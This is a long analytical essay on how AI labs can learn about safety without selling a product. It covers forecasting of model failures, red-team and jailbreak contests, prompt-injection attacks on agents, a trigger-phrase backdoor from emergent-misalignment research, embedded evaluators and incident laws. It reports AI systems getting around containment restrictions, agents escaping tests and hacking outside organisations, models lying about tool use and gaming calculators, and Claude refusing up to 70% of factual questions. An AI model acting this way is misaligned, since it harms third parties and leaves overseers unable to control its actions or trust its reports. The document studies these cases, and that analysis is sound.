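Sheahan and Carroll also graded the answers of 15 models from four companies to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and ranked the models by how often a grader found anything wrong. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool, the two rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). Petri generates its conversations without real users. If the agreement holds up, a lab that only wants to compare how well models behave may not need real conversations, public or private. Sheahan and Carroll weren't sure how to interpret the agreement. Petri is meant to measure rare and serious misconduct, but its overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults, which also show up in answers to WildChat prompts. Their grader was also an OpenAI model judging OpenAI's models alongside those of competitors.

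### Why the published averages differ

The average errors for WildChat in the paper and the companion post cover different categories and models. The paper's average is 2.44 across all categories for three models. The post's average is 3.6 for only the misalignment categories, such as lying about tools, and covers five models because Sheahan and Carroll added GPT-5 and an older model called o3. The closest equivalent in the paper is 2.5, for the misalignment categories and three models.

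A footnote in the post attributes the differences to the extra models. If these are simple averages, the rise from 2.5 with three models to 3.6 with five implies an average error of about 5 for the two added models, GPT-5 and o3. This is only a rough estimate, because the post also tracks a slightly different list of categories. It suggests that the accuracy of public data varies a good deal between models, and that a lab relying on WildChat would not know in advance how accurate the data would be for its own model.

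Sheahan and Carroll reported that errors were about 37 times larger in the six misalignment categories they marked as closest to agentic work than in the other two. The six included calculator hacking, lying about tools and making up facts.

The 37-fold figure can't be the same kind of average as the 3.6. The error ratio is never below 1, so an error 37 times larger must be at least 37. If six of the eight misalignment categories had errors that large, the average for all eight would be at least 28. Sheahan and Carroll don't explain the difference. Perhaps the 37 describes gaps in absolute rates, which would be bigger for common behaviours. GPT-5.4 presented made-up facts as true 322 times in 100,000 answers, but produced extremist content fewer than five times. Their statistical test found a significant difference in the same direction, but it also gives more weight to common behaviours.

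Their general conclusion is still plausible. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting, so they give a model few chances to misreport a long piece of work. But the 37 is a poor measure of how much worse public data is for agents. Sheahan and Carroll were also predicting failures on ChatGPT, where agentic use is much rarer than on Codex. Nobody has published a test of public conversations against the record of a real agent product.

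### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

The floor of one case in 200,000 messages applies to both OpenAI and smaller labs, and it is far too high for dangers such as help with a chemical weapon. Some researchers have tried to overcome this limit by extracting more information from each request.

A model may respond differently each time it gets the same request. Asked for a poison recipe, it might refuse 999 times and answer once. A single attempt would probably show only a refusal, but many attempts would reveal the 0.1% probability of an answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the elicitation probability. They measure it for every request in a test set and look at how the highest values grow as the set gets larger.

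To extrapolate, they convert each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Let $\psi_n$ be the score that only one request in $n$ exceeds. Theory about extreme values suggests that, for large $n$,

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

with constants $a$ and $b$. This is a straight line, so the researchers fit it to the ten riskiest requests in a small test and extend it to larger numbers.

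Suppose the worst request in 100 gets a harmful answer 0.1% of the time, and the worst in 1,000 gets one 1% of the time. On the straight line, each tenfold increase in requests multiplies $-\ln p$ by the same factor, here two thirds. The worst request in 10,000 should then get a harmful answer about 5% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%. A developer who saw almost only refusals in testing would learn that a widely used service would probably receive a request that regularly gets a harmful answer.

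Jones and colleagues tested whether a small sample of requests can predict the worst case in a much larger one. The requests were for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst case among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it can distinguish a danger that will never appear from one that will appear every week. Across their worst-case tests, the forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, so they tended to overestimate the danger.

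Jones and colleagues did this without users by having an AI model write the requests. The method is attractive to a lab with few or no users because it replaces some of the scale of a public service with computing power. However, it assumes that the test requests resemble the ones people will send. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when they don't, and they acknowledge that attackers adapt. They suggest building the test set from earlier use or a small beta test, which would require some users, though thousands may be enough where a company has millions. They could check the method only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, while the big chatbots handle billions of requests. Eight of the ten authors worked at Anthropic, which would benefit from a cheaper way to test its products, but the method does not require a product.

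*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes another shortcut, which is to alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sample answers from the altered version, and then correct mathematically for the alteration. With 500 samples, this method can estimate the probability of a harmful answer that the original model gives about once in 10,000 attempts at the same request. By the $3/p$ rule, ordinary sampling would take 30,000 attempts to have a good chance of seeing that answer once. A grant-funded lab with its own model would have the access to model internals that the method requires, but most of a company's customers would not.

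Both methods estimate how often known kinds of request lead to known kinds of harm. OpenAI wouldn't have learned from them in 2020 that people wanted to generate spam for dubious medical products.

### What an outside lab could recover

The difference between 1.75 and 2.44 may reflect more than the value of having a product, because the two sets of conversations differ in several ways. The private ones came from ChatGPT, the same service whose failures the researchers were forecasting, and were at most a few months old when the next model came out. The WildChat conversations were two or three years old and came from another website with unusual users. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates on ChatGPT often varied more from week to week under one model than between models, and concluded that they should have used the most recent conversations. Much of WildChat's disadvantage may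 therefore be due to its age.

A grant-funded lab that ran its own free chatbot would, like OpenAI, have recent conversations from the service it wanted to forecast. It wouldn't need OpenAI's scale. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 drew on about 200,000 earlier conversations, and WildChat collected about 80,000 a month, so a service of that size could supply enough in under three months. With its own model, the lab could also read the model's reasoning, which companies usually hide from outsiders. When the researchers hid that reasoning from their grader, the average error for misalignment on WildChat rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

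Without any users, the lab could still replay WildChat to each new model, audit the answers for surprises, rank its models, and estimate the rates of ordinary chat failures to within a factor of two or three. It couldn't carry out the fifth step, checking the forecast against reality, so it could miss large errors. Williams and colleagues discovered through this step that their forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21.

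Conversations from businesses and their agents are harder to replace with public data, because no public collection resembles them. OpenAI also left them out of its main forecasts, so its study doesn't measure how much they would have improved the predictions.

The researchers work for OpenAI, which profits from the belief that deployment is good for safety, and their finding that private data gives the best forecasts supports that belief. But they also published less convenient results, including a failure to beat the simplest guess and good forecasts from public data, and they urge AI companies to help build better public datasets. No outside team appears to have replicated the comparison. Anyone with API access to the same models can rerun the WildChat half and compare the results with the ChatGPT failure rates in the paper, but only OpenAI can check those rates.

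## Red teams and partnerships as substitutes for a product

A lab with no users can pay people to attack its model, and it can try to learn from companies that do have users. Anthropic paid attackers before it sold anything. In August 2022, more than six months before the public could use Claude, Deep Ganguli and colleagues published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, which describes 38,961 attempts by 324 crowd workers to make the company's models produce something harmful. Models trained on human feedback became harder to break as they grew larger, while the other kinds showed no such trend. About 50 workers made roughly four fifths of the attempts, so most of the evidence was limited to what those workers thought to try.

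### What paid attackers have found

Organised testing has since become larger and better paid. Much of it looks for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a model to answer many forbidden requests. Someone planning a serious attack would need answers to a long series of questions, so a trick that works on only one is much less useful to them.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's attempt to block universal jailbreaks with filters that check the user's requests and the model's answers. Anthropic trained the filters on examples that an AI model wrote from a list of rules about allowed and forbidden content. It then offered up to $15,000 to invited testers who could use one jailbreak to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded.

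The filters that the red teamers failed to beat were too strict to use, because they also blocked 44% of the traffic on Claude's own site. Anthropic retrained them to be less strict. In an automated test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against an unprotected model and 4.4% against the new filters. The new filters raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. In February 2025 Anthropic put this version online in a public demo with eight questions. In a week, 339 people sent about 300,000 messages over roughly 3,700 hours. Four of them got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak.

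The two contests show that a developer can get thousands of hours of adversarial testing without any customers, since people joined the demonstration for the challenge and some prize money. They don't show that an open crowd beats invited testers, because the contests differed in their filters, questions and entry rules.

The refusal figures, however, came from Claude's users. Attackers have no reason to notice that a filter also turns away a student with chemistry homework, so the strict filters would have looked perfect on the attackers' evidence alone. A lab without a service could have tested the strict filters on a public collection of conversations such as WildChat, where a refusal rate anywhere near 44% would have been obvious. A change of 0.38 percentage points is harder to measure on old conversations from unusual users.

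Anthropic still uses evidence from both red teams and deployment. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) reports about 1,700 further hours of attacks on a new set of filters that was more accurate and used less compute. Nobody found a jailbreak that drew answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. HackerOne, a company that organises bounties, helped the team, and government institutes in Britain and the United States and the non-profit FAR.AI attacked various versions. One colleague helped monitor the filters on real traffic.

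Companies increasingly sell agents that act on a customer's files and accounts, so chat filters are only part of the problem. In the spring of 2025, Gray Swan, a security company, ran a public contest in which people competed for money to make AI agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 agents in 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000 attempts succeeded. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker persuades a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records.

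That is about 3% of attempts, but an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 3.3% chance, 100 attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one success. The researchers found a similar pattern when they turned the best attacks into a standard test, in which nearly all agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, and larger or more capable models weren't reliably safer.

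Since late 2025, Gray Swan has repeated the exercise with a narrower aim, testing whether instructions hidden in material an agent reads, such as a web page or a document, can make it leak private data, destroy files or spend money. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan built these rounds with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart, and developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Reflection, the company that makes the Beam model, is also co-sponsoring a three-week bounty on agents as companies actually offer them. A grant-funded lab could pay to enter its own agent in the same way.

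These contests supply some of the lessons a company gets from selling agents, but their medical assistant works in a fictional clinic. A real clinic would connect the agent to old software, give some staff more access than they should have, and ask for things no contest designer thought of.

The best evidence that a body with no product can find serious weaknesses comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that has tested frontier models since November 2023. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Some systems took more effort than others. The expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

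AISI needed less time with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, finding a universal jailbreak of its safeguards against hacking after six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem, and that outside testers it engaged had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. AISI couldn't properly test that version, so the public has only OpenAI's word that the changes worked. A grant-funded lab could let its testers try again after such changes, and would have fewer commercial reasons to launch before they finished.

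### How testers differ from people who mean harm

Testers work to a brief, so paying more of them does not make up for what the brief leaves out. The 183 participants in Anthropic's bug bounty all had the same ten questions, and none of them had any reason to try the medical spam that had surprised OpenAI.

The brief also influences which defences a developer builds. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk that FAR.AI published, a tester said it took about five hours to get a model to help with biological misuse and about ten minutes to get other kinds of harmful help from the same model. The speaker attributed improvements in safeguards to developers' effort and investment, since more capable models are not automatically harder to break. Protecting against biological weapons first is sensible, but a lab that heard only from testers with that brief might not learn how many people wanted to use its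 model for romance scams, where its defences were much weaker.

Unlike criminals, testers also report what they find. The developer gets the successful method, usually with a record of each failed attempt, and can fix the weakness before anybody exploits it. A fraudster who discovers the same method keeps it secret or sells it, so a company learns about misuse of its product only when its detectors or partners catch somebody. People who argue for deployment tend to ignore this advantage of red teams over products.

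Testers can measure the strength of a safeguard better than real use can, because they know how much effort went into breaking it. AISI can report that a jailbreak took 40 times longer to find because it knows how many hours its own experts worked. A company that bans 100 hackers doesn't know how many hours they spent or how many others it missed, so it can't calculate how hard its model is to break. Real use does give a better idea of how often people try to break a safeguard and why. The 60,000 successes in Gray Swan's contest don't show how many people would try to steal a patient's records from a real clinic.

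Attackers' persistence may be the hardest thing for red teams to imitate. A tester who averages 16 hours on a problem moves on when the contest closes, whereas the operator of the virologists' platform that Anthropic shut down returned within days. Real attackers also have to hide, and a contest that scores one conversation at a time gives testers no reason to practise hiding.

Red teams can examine systems that customers never see. In early 2026, a staff member from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October, METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, done with someone from Redwood Research, another safety group. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities in the companies' internal systems, where customers would have been of little help.

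### Testing another company's models

Companies with products can share what they learn in several ways, some of which give outsiders more than others. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results that August. Both companies relaxed some of the external filters on their APIs so that the tests would measure the models themselves.

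When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as or better than Claude models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users do harm. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which kept their errors down but made them less useful. OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes. Each company could learn something from the other's tests, because they rest on different guesses about what could go wrong.

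Each company put its own test questions to the other's models and received the answers, but neither shared conversations with its users. Apart from the relaxed filters, any paying customer could have obtained the same answers. Such access is also easy to lose. Shortly before the results came out, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests.

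The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, offers information closer to what a lab without a product would miss. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats, and worrying capabilities in their models. A warning from another company that scammers had adopted a new tactic could save a small lab months. But members decide what to contribute, and very little of the information reaches the public. The Forum's founding criteria limit membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models. A grant-funded lab with a popular free service might qualify, but one that used its model only internally probably would not.

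Outside researchers can apply for free use of a company's models. OpenAI's programme has offered up to $1,000 of API credit, and Anthropic has one for work on AI safety. The researchers see only their own exchanges with the models, not other users'. The companies choose the applicants and can suspend their accounts. In 2024 several hundred researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to ban or sue people who tested their models in good faith, because the companies' terms of service forbade much of what such testing involves.

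This matters less for a grant-funded lab whose own model is as good as the commercial ones, because it already has better access to that model than any such programme provides. It would use a rival's API mainly to check whether a problem in its own model also appears in others.

### Emergent misalignment, a discovery made by outsiders

In February 2025 a team led by Jan Betley and Owain Evans, with several members at the non-profit Truthful AI, published *Emergent Misalignment*. They used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a copy of a model further on their own examples.

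The team trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the resulting model ordinary questions unrelated to programming. On a chosen set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. These included claims that AI should enslave humans, dangerous suggestions for people who were bored, and praise for dictators. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions.

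For comparison, a model trained on secure code stayed normal, and so did one trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The faulty code alone therefore didn't produce the harm, which seemed to depend on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. In another version, the team put the insecure code only in examples that contained a trigger phrase. That model misbehaved only when the phrase appeared, so it would have passed an ordinary safety test.

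The team came across the effect while following up earlier work on whether models can describe their own behaviour. OpenAI researchers then published a study in June 2025 that traced much of the behaviour in affected models to an internal pattern resembling a "toxic persona". They also found that a small amount of further training on good examples largely reversed it.

Supporters of commercial deployment can fairly claim this as a success. OpenAI sold access, an outside group did something with it that the company had not published, and the company learned how a small, narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly in general. The lesson applies to developers' training as well as customers', since developers' data may contain bad examples too.

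But Betley and colleagues were unusual customers. They weren't using the model to get work done, and their finding didn't draw on any other customer's conversations. They needed permission to fine-tune a strong model and some money for computing, and OpenAI could have given them both under a limited release. The effect also appeared, though usually less strongly, in models whose weights anyone can download, so they could have discovered some of it without OpenAI. A grant-funded lab could have run the same experiment on its own model, but its staff might not have thought of it. Opening a model to hundreds of outside groups makes it more likely that someone will, whether or not those groups pay.

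### Evaluators inside the companies

A new channel opened in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. More than two weeks later, the largest American developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House that encouraged independent auditing.

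Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a team from METR had begun work. It explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety but can let outsiders examine it and report their conclusions. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. Anthropic excluded customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models from that access.

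The exclusion of customer data matters for the argument about deployment because Anthropic is supposed to learn so much from users' conversations. METR's evaluators have the deepest access that any company has announced, but they still can't read those conversations. They can check Anthropic's reasoning about risk, its monitoring and its use of AI in research. If Anthropic concluded from user data that a certain failure was rare, METR would apparently have to trust Anthropic about the underlying records.

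OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations. The terms vary a good deal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month investigation of whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, beginning in early December, on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

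| Evaluator | What it may examine | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most of what the company's own risk assessors see, without customer data | Its findings, after narrow redactions that it may dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training records, tests and internal use | Two reports, after redactions; what staff say in conversation needs OpenAI's confirmation or separate proof |
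| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts | Its report, after redactions, with nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR will also study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledged that this project is narrower than the broad survey METR proposed. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will examine models' internals during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi thought Goodfire's project looked like contract work. He welcomed all four projects but argued that they do not meet Altman's promise. Transluce itself said its access was not comparable to an employee's.

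Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She pointed out that employees tell evaluators what the evaluators have missed. OpenAI answered that assessors may ask to speak to people outside the approved list, and that this kind of work has no agreed standards yet.

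Some OpenAI staff may still hesitate to talk to outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that the company dismissed three employees in October, and that two of them believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information.

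METR's first major report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. A grant-funded lab with a frontier model is also an AI developer, so redactions of this kind would keep it from seeing evidence it needs as a substitute for its own experience.

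Partnerships with outside reviewers can still correct a company's mistakes. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report before it had embedded staff, and in May it published its original review and an updated one, expecting Anthropic to revise the public report along the same lines. Anthropic could have got that criticism without selling anything. A lab with no product could invite METR in on better terms than either company has offered, because it would have fewer trade secrets to protect and no customer contracts.

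Evaluators also have limited time to use their access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face website in July 2026 during a cybersecurity test, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent a total of six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have much worse judgement than human researchers.

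Who pays for outside evaluation is also unsettled. METR took no money from OpenAI for the Hugging Face inquiry and had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it is an example of an organisation that learns about frontier models on donated money. Anthropic will pay Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic has said that pooled or government money would be better in the long run.

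All of this depends on pledges that the companies could drop. OpenAI's projects last for weeks or months and will end unless it renews them. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow their joint work with a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

### Incident reports that the law requires

A company can withdraw from a partnership more easily than from a legal duty. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The duty depends on the computing power used to train the model, so a grant-funded lab with a frontier model would also have to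 report.

The definition covers only deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights or the developer loses control of the model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases outside testing in which a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It would not have covered GPT-3's medical spam or the flattery in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

The reports stay out of public records, and the law creates no equivalent of the public reports on air crashes. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary, in aggregate and without names. Another lab might learn from the summary that several models had deceived their developers, but probably not what task the models were doing, what revealed the deception or how the developers responded.

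The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. An accompanying code of practice, which companies can choose to sign, sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers more everyday harms than California's, including serious harm to a person's health, to property or to fundamental rights. It could therefore cover some of the distress that OpenAI found among ChatGPT's users, if the company concluded that its model had contributed. Here too, the reports go to officials, who must protect trade secrets.

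California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the break-in at Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case goes to trial, other developers could learn from the evidence, but they would learn late and only about one company's failures, which OpenAI will dispute.

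These laws help governments most, since they will see incidents across several companies and could warn the others. California and the EU could also publish fuller accounts once the danger of copying has passed. Until they do, a lab without users learns less from reports made under these laws than from the companies' voluntary threat reports, which describe particular cases.

### Depending on other companies' products

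Someone who believes in learning from products can object that all these substitutes depend on other companies' products. Gray Swan's contestants attack agents that companies built to sell, AISI jailbreaks commercial models, and threat reports exist because some companies' customers are criminals. If every developer gave up its product, outsiders would have much less to study, so a grant-funded lab that claims to do without deployment is relying on deployment by others.

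The field as a whole does need safety lessons from commercial deployment. That would be a good argument against a law banning AI products, but it's a weaker argument against a particular lab that doesn't sell one. Doctors can learn from drug trials without every hospital running them, and several labs can use what one company discovers about romance scams. A person deciding whether to fund a lab without a product can assume that people will keep using ChatGPT and Claude.

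The reply depends on companies' willingness to share, and so far they have shared least of what the lab would need most. Anyone with an API key can test another company's model, and anyone can read the cases a company selects for its threat reports. But outsiders don't get the ordinary conversations, the failures the company decided not to publish, or the rate at which customers' agents go wrong. Even METR staff working inside Anthropic can't see customer data.

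Borrowed lessons also concern someone else's model, though the general ones carry over well. If scammers use ChatGPT to keep their accounts, they will probably try the same with any good model, and Gray Swan's attacks moved easily from one agent to another. Quirks of training may not carry over. Another developer can learn little about its own next model's odd habits from GPT-5.1's habit of using its browser as a calculator. To find such quirks, a lab has to study its own model, with red teams and with people who use it for real tasks.

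## Internal use, limited release and free public services

A lab can open a model first to its own employees, then to chosen partners, and then to anyone who visits a free website. OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities have tried these steps, so there is some evidence about how much a developer can learn from each before it sells anything.

### Staff as the first users

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI published its account of how staff had used a general-purpose model it had built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when blocked, but this one often kept trying, sometimes by getting around the restrictions meant to contain it.

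OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into tests. It found that a model with better results on these tests also behaved more safely in real use afterwards. It also trained the model to retain its instructions over long sessions, which its models had done less well as sessions grew longer. Then it built a monitor that follows a whole session, since a series of acceptable steps can add up to something nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause the work and prompt the user to review it.

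To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor, but it gave no counts. It also warned that the model can behave differently in a replay, so a replay without misbehaviour may only mean that the model happened to act differently that time. In the several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI saw no serious attempt to get past the safeguards.

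OpenAI concluded that the episode reinforced the value of iterative deployment. It is a good example of the cycle the company claims for its products, in which real use exposes a failure and the company then writes a new test and improves the model. In this case, no customers were involved. The episode also concerns long agentic work, which seemed the use most likely to require a commercial product. That guess now looks too strong, at least for programming and research, which a lab's own staff do every day.

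Staff use can also supply many sessions. If 200 employees each start five agent sessions every working day, the lab records about 250,000 a year, which gives it a 92% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 sessions. But those sessions come from 200 people with similar jobs, on the same network and under the same security rules. Few of them would ask the model to run a payroll or answer a patient's question, and probably none would try to use it for fraud. They also know the model well, and may tolerate behavior that would alarm an outside user.

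A lab with no customers can pause more easily, too. OpenAI could withdraw this model because only some employees depended on it.

### Incidents in testing, and who noticed them

Several of the most serious agent incidents of 2026 also happened during testing or training, and no customer reported them. Agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were evaluating reached the internet and broke into other organisations' systems.

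Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found the July intrusion into its own systems and worked out that an autonomous AI system had carried it out. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI apparently didn't know that its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face published its findings. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes a similar point about the delay. It also alleges, though the state has yet to prove it, that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped the test environment.

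Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. It began reading transcripts on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and had identified three incidents by the next day. Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that the search covered more than 141,000 evaluation runs. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything, according to the headline of Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026).

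California says OpenAI itself supplied the figure of 80 incidents cited in its lawsuit. That is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has had the same problem.

Any lab that tests strong agents can have accidents like these, and can learn from them if it monitors its tests. Anthropic and OpenAI had years of practice at monitoring customers but had not fully applied it to their own tests. Anthropic ran the evaluations without the filters and monitoring that it normally applies to models on general release, and OpenAI admitted after the Hugging Face attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. A grant-funded lab could easily make the same mistake, and might take longer to find out without a security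 team that has spent years dealing with fraud.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment, with its own safeguards. Internal deployment may become more important. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen people, that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep some future models inside the labs. Neither company has decided to do this for a whole generation of models, and OpenAI released new versions of Astra and Sol that same month. If they did, they would have to learn about their strongest models much as a lab without a product does. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company doesn't remove the risks.

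### GPT-2 and its research partners

Outsiders chosen for a limited release use a model for purposes that staff don't have. OpenAI first tried to learn from such users in 2019, before it had anything to sell, and the attempt is unusually well documented.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. The smallest, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), came out in February 2019. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November. OpenAI could study how people used the smaller models before deciding whether to release each larger one.

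OpenAI also let four research groups study the full model before its public release. The groups either signed a non-commercial agreement or generated text with the model through a secure interface.

- Cornell University tested how far people believe what the model writes. On a ten-point scale, readers gave the texts of the three larger versions average credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91.
- A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute trained copies of GPT-2 on texts from four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and showed that the copies could generate propaganda for each.
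- The University of Oregon developed tests for bias.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software can still recognise GPT-2's writing after somebody has trained the model further on their own texts.

OpenAI wrote that the small difference between 6.72 and 6.91 made it more inclined to release the full model. MIT Technology Review observed at the time that the partners had put numbers on threats that had been only speculative. In August OpenAI had estimated that a system for detecting machine-written text would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate to be useful, but in November its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output. OpenAI released the model anyway and published the detector with it.

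The search for actual misuse was much weaker. OpenAI had given away the weights, so it couldn't see what people did with them. Its staff instead watched public forums with a history of disinformation or organised abuse. They saw people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but found no evidence that anyone was writing the code, and those people seemed to understand little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that sophisticated criminals and state agencies are hard to observe this way. A hosted service would have given OpenAI better evidence of how people used the model.

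They did make one good forecast. Producing convincing messages in bulk still took a good deal of human supervision, and they thought this would encourage somebody to build a public API for the purpose, which would make misuse possible for unskilled people. OpenAI opened its own API seven months later and encountered the medical spam. Research with a handful of partners had already pointed to spam in general, and the service showed how much of it people wanted to produce and what they wanted it to advertise.

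Staged release has other limits. Early testers won't discover every use, and they may hesitate to publish embarrassing results if the developer can revoke their access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large AI models, therefore proposed a neutral board to choose who gets early access. The developer may also gain little time. By August 2019, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. The image generator Stable Diffusion launched in 2022 as a hosted service, with its weights to be released later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

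### The dispute over what GPT-2 meant

OpenAI, in its 2025 statement on safety, cited GPT-2 as its example of the "outsized caution" it had shown when it expected AGI to arrive in one jump.

Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, objected on X. He wrote that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it, because OpenAI released the model in steps and shared what it had learned at each one. He said that none of the caution had rested on a belief in sudden jumps, and that many security experts had thanked the company for it. Nolan also reported that many academic researchers in 2019 thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

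Brundage cared about this history because of the rule he thought OpenAI was drawing from it. He said the post seemed to set up a burden of proof in which concerns are alarmist and a company needs overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it holds anything back. He called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

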